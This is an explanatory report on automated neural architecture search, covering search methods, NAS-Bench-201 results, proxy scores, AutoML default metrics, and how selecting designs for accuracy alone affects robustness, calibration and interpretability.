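# What automated model-design searches optimize, and what happens to robustness, calibration and interpretability

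## How a program searches for a model design

Automated machine learning, or AutoML, is software that chooses a machine-learning model's type, settings or design. Architecture search is the branch of AutoML that deals with neural networks. A neural network passes its input, such as the pixels of a photograph, through a series of layers, each of which does simple arithmetic with adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs are mostly right. Before training, someone has to choose which layers the network has and how they connect, which is called its architecture or design. In architecture search, a program makes this choice by trying many designs and keeping the ones that score best.

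The idea goes back at least to the late 1980s, according to the survey *Neural Architecture Search* (White, Safari and colleagues, 2023). It became popular after *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (Zoph and Le, 2016), in which a program designed an image classifier that rivalled the best ones designed by people. The classifier misclassified 3.65% of the test images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 tiny colour photographs in ten classes.

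The score is usually accuracy, sometimes combined with speed or size. A search can therefore find a design with an excellent score without having selected for any of its other properties. This report covers three of those properties: robustness (whether the network still works when something disturbs its input), calibration (whether its stated confidence matches how often it is right) and analyzability (whether people can work out why it does what it does).

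### Space, strategy, evaluation

The survey *Neural Architecture Search* (Elsken, Metzen and Hutter, 2018) divides every search into three parts. The search space is the set of designs the program may pick from. The search strategy is the rule for choosing which design to try next. The third part is a method of estimating how good a candidate is. *HERCULES* (Gambella, Pittorino and Roveri, 2026) still uses this division, but its list of strategies includes large language models alongside the older methods.

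Two popular search spaces hold about 10^18 and 10^35 designs, which is too many to train them all, so researchers can only learn what the average network is like by sampling. Dong and Yang (2020), in *NAS-Bench-201*, deliberately built a small space and trained every network in it. That space is the running example from here on.

All the networks in NAS-Bench-201 share one skeleton. It begins with a convolution, a layer that slides a small filter across the image. Then come three stacks of five identical cells, with fixed blocks between the stacks that shrink the image, and a final layer that outputs a probability for each class. The search chooses only the cell. A cell has 4 nodes, each holding an intermediate version of the image, and an edge runs from every node to every later one, which makes 6 edges. Each edge carries one of 5 operations:

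- a convolution with a 3×3 filter
- a convolution with a 1×1 filter
- 3×3 average pooling, which replaces each value with the mean of its neighbourhood
- skip, which copies the values unchanged
- zero, which removes the edge

Each node sums its inputs. A design assigns one of five operations to each of the six edges, so there are 5^6 = 15,625 possible designs. For example, one design uses 3×3 convolutions on edges 1→2, 1→3 and 2→4, average pooling on 2→3, and skip connections on 1→4 and 3→4.

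Many of the 15,625 designs are duplicates. For example, if the edge 1→2 is a skip, node 2 is a copy of node 1, and swapping the operations on 1→3 and 2→3 changes nothing. Dong and Yang count 12,751 distinct designs after merging the duplicates that skips create, and 6,466 after also merging those that zeros create. *NATS-Bench* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2020) later added 32,768 designs that differ in layer width but not in wiring.

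This small space is valuable because other researchers reused the same trained networks to study other questions. Jung, Lukasik and Keuper (2023), in *Neural Architecture Design and Robustness*, attacked all 6,466 networks to test their robustness, and *A Benchmark Study on Calibration* (2023) covers the calibration of the same 6,466.

### One search from start to finish

*Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search* (Real, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2018) introduced a version of evolutionary search that Dong and Yang ran on their search space. They split CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images in half, using 25,000 to train candidates and 25,000 as validation images to score them. The search does not use the dataset's 10,000 test images.

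The program picks ten cells at random. It builds a network from each, trains it for 12 epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training images) and records the share of validation images that the network gets right. In each cycle that follows, the program draws ten members of this population at random, repeats allowed, and takes the most accurate as the parent. It copies the parent's cell with one small random change, such as replacing a skip with pooling. It trains and scores the child, adds it to the population, and removes the oldest member, even if that member is the most accurate. Real and colleagues argue that removing the oldest keeps the search from focusing too soon on designs that did well early. When 12,000 seconds of training time have run out, the program returns its most accurate cell. That cell's accuracy on the test images after 200 epochs of training is considered only after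 the search ends.

Dong and Yang had already trained every network, so their program could look up the scores, which cut the search time from 12,000 seconds to 0.02 seconds. They repeated the search 500 times.

Random search is a simpler method that tries designs at random until the budget runs out and keeps the most accurate one. White and colleagues point out that the best of k random designs will on average be in the top 100/k percent of the space, so a hundred tries should reach the top 1%. Other methods struggle to beat random search when many designs in the space are good, but do so much more easily when the space is large and varied.

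In reinforcement learning the program has a controller that learns from rewards. Zoph and Le's controller was itself a neural network, and it wrote out a design one choice at a time: filter height, filter width, number of filters, and so on for each layer. The reward R came from the finished network's validation accuracy. To improve the controller's own weights θ, they followed this estimate of the direction in which the expected reward rises:

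$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_{\theta}\log P(a_t \mid a_{t-1},\dots,a_1;\theta)\,(R_k-b)$$

Here m is the number of designs in a batch, a_t is the t-th choice in a design, and b is a running average of past rewards. Choices become more probable if their design's reward is above b and less probable if it is below. Zoph and Le's controller tried 12,800 networks, using 800 graphics processors (GPUs) at once.

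### Gradient-based search

Evolution, random search and reinforcement learning all train candidates one at a time. Liu, Simonyan and Yang (2018), in *DARTS* (short for differentiable architecture search), found a way around that. They put every candidate operation on every edge at once, and the program learns how much of each to use. The output of the edge from node i to node j becomes a mixture:

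$$y=s_1\,o_1(x)+\dots+s_K\,o_K(x),\qquad s_k=\frac{e^{\alpha_k}}{e^{\alpha_1}+\dots+e^{\alpha_K}}$$

Here x is the output of node i, y is what reaches node j along this edge, o_1 to o_K are the available operations, and each operation has its own adjustable number α on each edge. The fraction is a softmax, which turns the α's into positive shares, s_1 to s_K, that add up to 1. The NAS-Bench-201 cell has 6 edges and 5 operations, so there are 6 × 5 = 30 of these numbers, and if they all start at zero, each operation starts with a share of one fifth. Instead of choosing among 15,625 separate designs, the search can now adjust 30 continuous numbers, using the gradient to determine whether to raise or lower each one.

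The problem to solve has two levels:

$$\min_{\alpha}\;\mathcal{L}_{val}(w^*(\alpha),\alpha)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w^*(\alpha)=\arg\min_{w}\,\mathcal{L}_{train}(w,\alpha)$$

The loss ℒ is a number that falls as the network gives more probability to the right answers. The inner level of the search finds the weights w that minimize the loss on the training images for a given design. The outer level finds the design α that minimizes the loss on the validation images, given those weights. Searches that use evolution or reinforcement learning have the same two levels, but they try separate designs instead of adjusting α, and they usually score them by accuracy. Solving the problem exactly would require a full training run for every small change to α. Liu and colleagues instead approximate the finished weights by taking one more training step from the current weights. Their program alternates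 between one step on α, using validation images, and one step on w, using training images. At the end, it keeps the strongest operations and discards the rest, along with the weights. The resulting network then trains from scratch.

When Liu and colleagues fitted α and w together on all the data, the best cell had a test error of 4.16% on CIFAR-10, worse than the 3.29% from random search. The two-level version, which uses separate validation images, reached 2.76%. Its search took four GPU-days, compared with 2,000 for a well-known reinforcement-learning search and 3,150 for Real and colleagues' evolutionary search.

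The results on NAS-Bench-201 are quite different. Dong and Yang ran each method on CIFAR-10 and then tested the chosen cells on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in 100 classes) and ImageNet-16-120 (photographs shrunk to 16×16 pixels, in 120 classes). ResNet in the table is a well-known hand-designed network whose cell is in the search space.

| Source of the cell | CIFAR-10 test accuracy (%) | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-16-120 |
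|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 93.70 | 71.04 | 44.57 |
| Reinforcement learning | 93.85 | 71.71 | 45.24 |
| Evolution | 93.92 | 71.84 | 45.54 |
| DARTS | 54.30 | 15.61 | 16.32 |
| ResNet | 93.97 | 70.86 | 43.63 |
| Best cell in the space | 94.37 | 73.51 | 47.31 |

In Dong and Yang's search space, random search, reinforcement learning and evolution finish within about 0.2 points of one another on CIFAR-10, which is less than the typical spread between repeated runs of any one of them. DARTS collapsed there, putting a skip connection on every edge, so its cells do no computing. Dong and Yang suspect that its settings suited the space it was designed for but not theirs. Because search methods differ, a finding about DARTS networks may not apply to evolved ones.

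### Why the program judges candidates early

Training is the expensive part. Real and colleagues evaluated 20,000 candidates in one experiment, which kept 450 GPUs busy for about seven days, and each candidate got 25 epochs. The winners later got 600. At 600 epochs apiece the same experiment would have lasted some 24 weeks, even without making the networks any bigger. So nearly every search ranks designs by a proxy score, a cheap stand-in for the accuracy that the fully trained network would have. (Whether this habit favours networks that are easier to attack, as Pang, Xi and colleagues (2021), in *On the Security Risks of AutoML*, argue, is a matter for a later section.)

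Dong and Yang could check how well the stand-in predicted final accuracy because they had the final accuracies too. Validation accuracy after a complete 12-epoch run, in which the step size of training shrinks to zero by the end, had a correlation of 0.91 with final validation accuracy. The correlation was only 0.75 when a 200-epoch run was stopped at epoch 12, and 0.79 at epoch 100, so a short complete run is a better guide than a long one stopped halfway. The shares that DARTS had learned were almost useless as a guide because their correlation with the true accuracies was below 0.1.

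### Measuring what the search did not score

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly after a particular attack or corruption. An attack is a change to the input, often too small for a person to notice, that is meant to make the network fail. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) report a network that classified 99.2% of handwritten digits correctly, but only 6.4% after a one-step attack.

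The standard attack in this literature is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It repeats the update

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x\mathcal{L}(\theta,x^{t},y)\right)\right)$$

where x is the original image, y its correct label, θ the network's weights, and α now a step size. The gradient shows, for each colour value of each pixel, whether raising or lowering it would increase the network's loss. The attack moves every value by α in the harmful direction. The projection Π then pulls back any value that has strayed more than a set limit ε from the original. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used ε = 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Seven steps of size 2 could carry a value 14 away from where it began, and the projection holds it at 8.

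They also proposed the usual defence. Standard training minimizes the loss on ordinary images. Adversarial training minimizes the loss on the worst image within the limit:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}\mathcal{L}(\theta,x+\delta,y)\right]$$

In practice this means running PGD on each batch of training images and training on the results. Doing so lowered the clean accuracy of their large CIFAR-10 network from 95.2% with standard training to 87.3%. The adversarially trained network's robust accuracy at ε = 8 was 56.1% against the one-step attack, 50.0% against 7-step PGD and 45.8% against 20-step PGD. A robust accuracy figure therefore means little without the attack and its settings. Jung and colleagues also used PGD, but they ran 40 steps and steered each image towards the class to which the network gave the lowest probability. All their networks had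 standard training. They also tested them on 15 kinds of non-adversarial corruption, such as noise and blur, at 5 levels of severity.

Calibration concerns the probability that a network attaches to its answer. Among all the answers that it gives with 80% confidence, about 80% should be right. The common measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, one sorts n predictions by confidence into m groups, or bins, B_1 to B_m, and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence. In the notation of *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021):

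$$\widehat{\mathrm{ECE}}=\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{|B_i|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{accuracy}(B_i)-\mathrm{confidence}(B_i)\bigr|$$

Suppose a network makes 100 predictions, which fall into two bins by confidence. The first bin has 60 predictions with an average confidence of 95%, and 51 of them (85%) are right. The second has 40 predictions with an average confidence of 65%, and 28 of them (70%) are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.10 and 0.05, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08. The network is overconfident in the first bin and underconfident in the second, and both gaps increase the ECE. Real measurements use more bins; *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) uses 15. The same paper shows that temperature scaling, which rescales a trained network's outputs by one fitted number, removes much of the error on most datasets, so poor calibration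 doesn't necessarily rule out a design.

Analyzability is how well people can use a model's internals or written reasoning to work out why it behaves as it does. Unlike the ECE, it has no agreed formula. Anyone measuring it has to choose a proxy measure and defend that choice, which makes the evidence harder to compare.

### Worse than what?

Suppose a search that optimizes accuracy returns a network with 25% robust accuracy under some attack (an invented figure). Whether the search harmed robustness depends on what that network is compared with.

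One baseline is a design picked at random from the same search space, or better, the average over many such designs. Random search doesn't provide this baseline, because it keeps the most accurate of its picks and so optimizes accuracy like any other search strategy. If the average design in the space has 32% robust accuracy and the design the search chose has less, the search has *selected against* robustness, meaning that it did worse than chance.

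Now suppose the average is 20%. The search has done no damage, and may even have helped. But if a search that scored robust accuracy would have found a network with 40% in the same space, the accuracy search missed a possible gain. This is *neglect*, a result worse than that of a search that scores the property, but no worse than a random pick. The remedy for neglect is to add the property to the score. Under selection against the property, people who leave the score unchanged would do better on that property by picking a network at random.

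The remaining baseline is a hand-designed network. It is useful for deciding whether to use the program's design or a person's, but it is a poor test of the search itself. Every design in a search space shares a skeleton and a set of possible operations, and a gap between searched and hand-designed networks may come from those rather than from the search. It helps that Pang and colleagues also compare both with randomly picked designs. This problem mostly disappears in NAS-Bench-201, because ResNet's cell is one of the candidates.

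Comparing the calibration of searched and randomly picked designs can mislead, because some random picks are broken networks. Some cells in NAS-Bench-201 have the zero operation on all three edges into the last node, so no signal passes through and the network can only guess. On ten classes it will be right a tenth of the time, and if its confidence is also about a tenth, its ECE will be close to zero. A search that avoids such cells will seem to have selected against calibration when it only avoided broken networks, so any comparison with a random pick needs to report clean accuracy as well.

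## What published searches have been told to optimize

Almost every published search optimizes accuracy or something close to it, such as validation loss. Since 2016, researchers have mainly added speed, memory and energy to the objective, and found ways to estimate accuracy with less compute. Some searches also score robustness, but few score calibration or how easy the model is to analyze.

### Accuracy and loss

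Zoph and Le trained each candidate for 50 epochs and used the cube of its highest validation accuracy from the last five as the controller's reward. Cubing keeps the candidates in the same order but widens the gaps near the top. Going from 50% to 55% accuracy adds 0.04 to the reward, while going from 90% to 95% adds 0.13.

They also searched for a language model, a network that predicts the next word of a text. The usual score for this task is perplexity, which is lower for better models. A network that always spread its probability evenly over 60 words, including the right one, would have a perplexity of 60. The reward was

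$$R=\frac{c}{(\text{validation perplexity})^2}$$

where c is a constant, usually 80. Halving the perplexity therefore quadruples the reward.

Most other reinforcement-learning searches also reward validation accuracy, according to White and colleagues. Liu and colleagues used validation loss for DARTS because accuracy has no useful gradient. Accuracy stays constant until an answer changes from wrong to right, and then it jumps, whereas loss changes smoothly. Validation loss also depends on the network's probabilities, so it bears on calibration, as a later section explains. Liu and colleagues ran their search four times, trained each resulting cell from scratch for 100 epochs, and kept the one that did best on the validation images. *Bilevel Optimization for Neural Architecture Search* (2026) still uses validation loss to choose the design.

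### Adding speed to the score

A classifier that runs on a phone has to be fast as well as accurate. *MnasNet* (2018), by a team at Google, introduced a search that multiplies the accuracy of a model m by a penalty for slowness:

$$R(m)=\mathrm{ACC}(m)\times\left[\frac{\mathrm{LAT}(m)}{T}\right]^{w}$$

LAT(m) is the latency, the time the model takes to process one image, and T is a target, which the team set at 75 milliseconds. The exponent w is negative, so slower models get less reward. The team had observed that doubling the latency usually brings a relative gain of about 5% in accuracy. They chose w so that the slow and the fast version would earn about the same reward, which requires 1.05 × 2^w = 1, and so w ≈ −0.07.

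The team also describes a stricter setting, in which w is 0 for models that meet the target and −1 for models that miss it. The table shows four networks under both settings. Accuracy is measured on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and latency is measured on a Pixel 1 phone. MobileNetV2 was designed by hand, and NASNet-A comes from an earlier search that ignored latency.

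| Network | Accuracy (%) | Latency (ms) | Reward, w = −0.07 | Reward, strict setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 72.0 | 75 | 0.720 | 0.720 |
| NASNet-A | 74.0 | 183 | 0.695 | 0.303 |
| MnasNet-A1 | 75.2 | 78 | 0.750 | 0.723 |
| MnasNet-A3 | 76.7 | 103 | 0.750 | 0.558 |

NASNet-A is two points more accurate than MobileNetV2 but gets a lower reward because it takes more than twice as long to run. The two MnasNet models tie under the mild penalty, as the team intended, but A1 scores far higher under the strict one. These rewards are for fully trained networks, whereas the controller's reward during the search used accuracy after five epochs of training. The team fully trained only 15 of about 8,000 candidates.

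When w is the same for all models, changing the target T multiplies every reward by the same number, so T doesn't affect the ranking. *MnasFPN* (2019) omits T. It searches for object detectors, which locate and name things in an image, and its reward is mAP(m) × LAT(m)^w, where mAP (mean average precision) is the standard accuracy measure for detection.

The Google team timed every candidate on real phones because counting arithmetic operations, though easier, can give a poor estimate of speed. NASNet-A takes 183 milliseconds per image and the hand-designed MobileNetV1 takes 113, although they need almost the same number of multiply-adds (564 and 575 million).

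Later searches score many other aspects of efficiency. Gambella and colleagues list 23 metrics from the searches they survey, and 13 of them measure size, speed, memory, energy or something similar. Some searches combine efficiency and accuracy into one number, as MnasNet does. Others require a minimum level of efficiency and maximize accuracy among the designs that meet it. Others return a Pareto front, the set of designs that cannot be improved on one objective without getting worse on another.

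A cost term could also affect properties it doesn't measure. Gambella and colleagues observe that robustness tends to grow with model size. If that holds within a search space, a search that rewards small networks could lower robustness even where a search for accuracy alone would not.

### Scores that need no training

To save compute, some searches score networks without training them. This training-free score, or zero-cost proxy, usually needs one pass of data through the network and one pass of gradients back. In *CoRA-NAS*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured times of roughly 10 to 700 milliseconds per design.

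The simplest training-free score is the number of weights (the parameter count). Another, nwot, is low when different images switch on nearly the same units in the network, because the network will then be hard to train to tell those images apart. A third, jacov, is higher when small changes to different images affect the network's output in different ways.

Researchers have validated these scores mainly against clean accuracy. *NAS-Bench-Suite-Zero* (Krishnakumar, White and colleagues, 2022) evaluated 13 of them on 28 tasks and found that they carry substantially different information. Adding all 13 to the models that some searches use to predict accuracy improved the predictions by up to 42%.

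Some of the scores measure nearly the same thing, though. *ZAPS* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.996 between parameter count and the number of arithmetic operations in NAS-Bench-201. Yang and colleagues also cite earlier work showing that synflow, a popular score computed from the absolute values of the weights, is in effect a smooth parameter count, so a search that uses such a score largely rewards size.

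Yang and colleagues ranked all 15,625 designs in NAS-Bench-201 by each score and compared the rankings with test accuracy after full training. On CIFAR-10, the rank correlation was 0.753 for parameter count, 0.769 for synflow and 0.915 for a newer score called MeCo, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation. But a score that ranks the whole space better can still lead to worse selections. When the researchers used each score to select a design from 3,000 random ones, the designs selected with MeCo averaged 93.12% test accuracy, and those selected with parameter count averaged 93.71%.

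The ranking of the scores also changes with the search space. In the part of NATS-Bench where designs differ only in layer width, parameter count had a correlation of 0.824 with accuracy, compared with 0.747 for a combination of five training-free scores. Yang and colleagues conclude that no single score reliably beats counting parameters in both kinds of space. They instead train a small sample of designs for a few epochs and use the results to correct the ranking, which takes about 1% of the computation needed to train every design fully. This raised the correlation in the width space to 0.894.

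In *Bayesian Optimization in Sequence-to-Architecture Latent Space for Zero-Shot NAS* (2026), the search phase optimizes only a training-free score called VKDNW. Computing the score takes a single pass with random input data, so the objective uses no real images or accuracy measurements. Accuracy matters only indirectly, because VKDNW's developers had checked that the score correlates with it.

Lukasik, Moeller and Keuper (2023), in *An Evaluation of Zero-Cost Proxies*, tested whether such scores also predict robustness. They used 15 scores for each of the 6,466 distinct designs in NAS-Bench-201, and the robust accuracies that Jung and colleagues had measured. They fitted a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict robust accuracy from the scores. They fitted it on 80% of the designs and tested it on the rest, then repeated the test using only the score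 that had most influenced the full model's predictions.

The table gives R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions as good as always guessing the average, and negative for worse ones. The attack is PGD, limited to ε = 1 on the 0–255 scale.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy, one score | PGD accuracy, one score | Clean accuracy, all 15 | PGD accuracy, all 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.84 | −0.31 | 0.97 | 0.65 |
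| CIFAR-100 | 0.74 | 0.09 | 0.96 | 0.69 |
| ImageNet-16-120 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.93 | 0.84 |

On CIFAR-10, jacov is the single score in both columns. It predicts clean accuracy well, but its predictions of PGD accuracy are worse than guessing the average. On ImageNet-16-120, it predicts both about equally well, so the failure depends on the data. Lukasik and colleagues plot the strength of each correlation but not its direction, so their results don't show whether choosing designs by jacov or another of these scores would raise or lower robustness.

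### Default settings of AutoML tools

Much of AutoML deals with tables, such as customer records, in which each row is a case and each column a fact about it. The software trains many models of different types and ranks them by a default metric unless the user chooses another.

AutoGluon, an open-source tool, uses accuracy as its default metric for classification. The version hosted on AWS, Amazon's cloud service, has a different default when there are only two classes. The table also lists the defaults given in H2O's documentation page *sort_metric* and in Red Hat's *AutoML evaluation metrics*.

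| Tool | Two classes | More than two classes | Predicting a number |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGluon | accuracy | accuracy | root mean squared error |
| AutoGluon hosted by AWS | AUC | accuracy | root mean squared error |
| H2O | AUC | mean per-class error | deviance |
| Red Hat | accuracy | accuracy | R² |

AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case (for a bank predicting defaults, a customer who defaults) gets a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen negative one. AUC depends only on the order of the probabilities, so dividing them all by ten would leave it unchanged but ruin the calibration of a well-calibrated model. Mean per-class error is the error rate averaged over the classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. Deviance is a loss that, in the simplest case, equals the mean squared error.

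None of the default classification metrics in the table directly rewards good calibration. Log loss, which most neural classifiers minimize in training, does take the predicted probabilities into account, and AWS's *Metrics and validation* describes it as a measure of their quality. According to *H2O AutoML*, H2O by default uses log loss to decide when to stop training a classifier but ranks the finished models by another metric. A search can therefore have objectives besides the metric on its leaderboard, and these may also affect which model wins.

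The winning model is often an ensemble, a combination of several models. AutoGluon's *TabularPredictor.fit* includes a weighted ensemble by default and tunes the weights to improve the chosen metric on validation data. H2O builds stacked ensembles, in which one more model learns to combine the others' predictions. According to H2O's *sort_metric* page, a stacked ensemble usually stays in first place even if the user changes the metric. Explaining an ensemble's predictions requires understanding several models and the rule that combines them, and the default metrics do not penalize this added complexity.

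Ensembles can be slow because several models have to run for each prediction. AutoGluon lets users limit prediction time, but the limit is off by default. According to AWS, Amazon's Autopilot tool offers latency as a metric only in the mode that builds ensembles.

### Searches over language-model designs

Large language models take a lot of computation to run, so searches over their designs also score efficiency. Gambella and colleagues describe three such searches. One, LoNAS, starts from a trained model and makes its layers narrower, trading accuracy on benchmarks such as commonsense and mathematics questions against the number of arithmetic operations. A follow-up, which the survey labels LoNAS-2, can also remove entire blocks of layers. One of its models, with 6.06 billion parameters, scores 44.49% on a mix of commonsense and mathematics questions and has a latency of 86 milliseconds.

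Composer, from Meta's FAIR laboratory, searches over the order and proportion of attention layers, which combine information from different positions in the text, and MLP layers, which process each position separately. Standard designs alternate the two. Composer's objectives are accuracy, latency, training time, and the size of the KV cache, the memory that holds intermediate results for the text so far. It runs its search on a small synthetic dataset, another proxy for the tasks that matter. None of these three searches has an objective for robustness, calibration or analyzability.

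Language models can also do the designing. Jeong, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Agentic Neural Architecture Search*, had one propose networks for 17 tasks and define a search space around the best proposal. The score was still the usual one for each task, such as accuracy or mean absolute error on validation data, measured after 30% of the planned training. (Other objectives that researchers have given to AI agents come up in a later section.)

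### How often robustness is an objective

Gambella and colleagues compiled tables of 77 search methods. The tables list accuracy as an objective for every method except NAAS, in some cases as an average over a sequence of tasks. For NAAS, they list only energy, latency and the product of the two.

By the survey's classification, 39 of the 77 have a robustness objective, but the term covers very different things:

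| What the network should withstand | Search methods |
|---|---|
| Adversarial attacks | 9 |
| Small changes to its weights or design | 9 |
| Different domains, groups of people or kinds of input | 9 |
| Noise in the memory hardware that stores its weights | 7 |
| Changes in the time or energy available | 4 |
| Background noise in audio | 1 |
| No robustness objective | 38 |

Only 9 of the survey's 77 methods (12%) target adversarial attacks. Its "different domains" category is broad enough to include a search that merges language models, for which the survey reports accuracy on Japanese mathematics and language tests.

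The share across the whole field is probably below 12%, because Gambella and colleagues chose methods that address efficiency, robustness or continual learning (learning new tasks without forgetting old ones). Their sample is also small compared with the almost 700 papers on architecture search that Lukasik and colleagues report for 2022 alone. Of the 15 earlier surveys that Gambella and colleagues compare, 12 cover efficiency at least partly and only 2 cover robustness, one of which is about noise in hardware.

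Researchers sometimes test a network for a kind of robustness that their search did not optimize. FlatNAS optimizes accuracy, model size and resistance to small changes in the weights. Its developers also tested the finished network on corrupted images, where its accuracy averaged 73.42%, compared with 90.66% on the ordinary CIFAR-10 images. GeNAS adds noise to the weights during the search. The resulting network correctly classifies 76.10% of ordinary ImageNet photographs but only 5.65% of those in ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong.

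None of the 77 methods lists calibration or analyzability as an objective. This count is weaker evidence than the one for robustness, because Gambella and colleagues were not looking for either property, and searches that reward interpretability do exist, as a later section shows. The absence of calibration is still surprising, because some of the surveyed networks depend on it. Early-exit networks save time by stopping at an intermediate layer once their confidence passes a threshold, and at least three of the searches choose those thresholds automatically. Gambella and colleagues warn that poorly calibrated confidence makes these exits fragile, but they report no calibration figures for these networks in their tables.

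## Theory: what selecting on one score does to a property nobody scored

A search that ranks designs by accuracy alone can still affect the robustness or calibration of the design it selects, because those properties may rise or fall with accuracy across the search space. The size of this effect depends on how strongly the property correlates with accuracy and on how many designs the search tries.

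### The basic result

Let A be a design's accuracy and S its score on a property that the search ignores, such as robust accuracy. Put both on a standard scale by subtracting the average over the search space and dividing by the standard deviation, so that 0 is an average design and 1 is one standard deviation better. Assume that A and S are jointly normal, which means roughly that a scatter plot of the designs forms an elliptical cloud. If their correlation is ρ, then

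$$S=\rho A+\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,Z$$

where Z is normal with an average of 0 and independent of A. Knowing a design's accuracy gives no information about Z, so

$$\mathbb{E}[S\mid A=a]=\rho a$$

Now suppose a program tries n designs at random and keeps the most accurate. It never looked at Z, so the winner's Z is still 0 on average, and the winner's expected S is ρ times its expected accuracy:

$$\mathbb{E}[S_{\text{winner}}]=\rho\,m_n,\qquad m_n=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}x\,n\,\Phi(x)^{n-1}\varphi(x)\,dx$$

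Here m_n is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution, φ is the bell curve, and Φ(x) is the chance that one draw falls below x. The integral follows from an argument in *The power of selection* (2022). All n draws fall below x with probability Φ(x)^n, and the derivative of that probability is the density of the largest draw. The integral has no exact formula, but *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* compares several ways to compute it. The expected maximum is about 1.54 for 10 draws, 2.51 for 100, 3.24 for 1,000 and 3.85 for 10,000.

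The table shows this calculation for 1,000 designs, using an invented mean of 30% and standard deviation of 5 points for robust accuracy in the search space. A search that ranked the same number of designs by S would reach S = 3.24, or 46.2% robust accuracy.

| Correlation ρ | Expected S of the most accurate design | Its robust accuracy | Shortfall from a search on S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.97 | 34.9% | 11.3 points |
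| 0 | 0 | 30.0% | 16.2 points |
| −0.3 | −0.97 | 25.1% | 21.1 points |

Only the negative correlation produces selection against robustness. With ρ = 0.3, the accuracy search improves robustness but still neglects it, missing 70% of the available improvement. The fraction it captures is ρ however many designs it tries, because m_n is a factor in both the improvement it achieves and the improvement available, and so cancels.

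These are averages, and a single search can produce the opposite result. With ρ = 0.3, the winner still has about a 16% chance of being less robust than the average design, and with ρ = −0.3 it has the same chance of being more robust. The robustness of one searched network is therefore weak evidence about ρ.

When ρ is negative, larger searches do more damage to the unscored property, but the damage grows slowly. With ρ = −0.3, the expected loss is 0.46 standard deviations after 10 designs, 0.75 after 100, 0.97 after 1,000 and 1.16 after 10,000.

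The calculation is for random search. Evolution and gradient-based methods may also favour certain designs among equally accurate ones, as when DARTS filled its cells with skip connections. This preference could shift S in a way that ρ doesn't capture.

The most accurate design may not be the most robust one even if the search does not harm robustness. In simulations from *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, the correlation between two variables has to be about 0.91 for the same item out of 100 to have an even chance of coming first on both. For any correlation below 1, that chance falls towards 1/n as the number of items, n, grows, even though the winner's expected S keeps rising.

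### Correlation among the best designs

The correlation between accuracy and another property can be much stronger over a whole search space than among its best designs. One reason is that the best designs have similar accuracies. If the two properties are jointly normal, a correlation of 0.8 over the whole space falls to 0.38 among the most accurate 1%, and a correlation of 0.3 falls to 0.10. A commenter on the essay *Why the tails come apart* compares this to covering most of a scatter plot with paper. The points still showing look less like a line, even if they come from the middle of the plot.

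This kind of weakening doesn't change the basic result. The expected S at a given accuracy a is still ρa, where ρ is the value for the whole space. The scatter around that line stays as wide as before, while the range of accuracies shrinks.

The more serious problem is that the cloud of designs may not be an ellipse. For example, 10% of the designs in a space might be broken, with 10% clean and 10% robust accuracy. The other 90% work, with an average clean accuracy of 90% (standard deviation 2 points) and an average robust accuracy of 40% (standard deviation 5 points). If the correlation between clean and robust accuracy is −0.5 among the working designs, it is +0.86 over the whole space, because the broken designs are bad at both.

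A search over 1,000 of these designs picks a working one with about 96% clean accuracy. The search selects against robustness, even though clean and robust accuracy have a strong positive correlation. The chosen design's expected robust accuracy is about 32%, below both the 37% average of the whole space and the 42% that a straight line fitted to all the designs would have predicted.

Broken designs can also lower the correlation. A network that gives every CIFAR-10 image the same answer keeps its 10% accuracy under any attack, while a working network with standard training may score 0% under a strong one. In a space containing both kinds, the broken designs would have the highest accuracy under attack.

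Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Robust NAS Under Adversarial Training*, found a milder version of this problem in NAS-Bench-201. The clean and robust rankings agree less well among good designs than among poor ones (a later section covers the measured correlations). To predict what a search will do, it helps to check how well the rankings agree among the top designs as well as across the whole space.

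### Why accurate networks might be easier to attack

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, describe an artificial task in which high accuracy makes high robustness impossible. Each input belongs to class y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and has one strong feature and d weak ones:

$$x_1=\begin{cases}+y & \text{with probability } p\\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p\end{cases}\qquad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1}\sim\mathcal{N}(\eta y,1)$$

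With p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time. One weak feature is right 51.2% of the time, since its mean of ±0.03 is tiny compared with its standard deviation of 1. But the average of all 10,000 weak features has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is right 99.9% of the time. A classifier trained for accuracy will therefore rely on the weak features.

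An attacker who can change every feature by 0.06 can shift the average of the weak features from 0.03 to −0.03, which makes the classifier that relies on them wrong 99.9% of the time. The same attack can't flip the sign of the strong feature, which is always +1 or −1.

The result covers every possible classifier. If its clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ, then its robust accuracy against an attack of size 2η or more is at most

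$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

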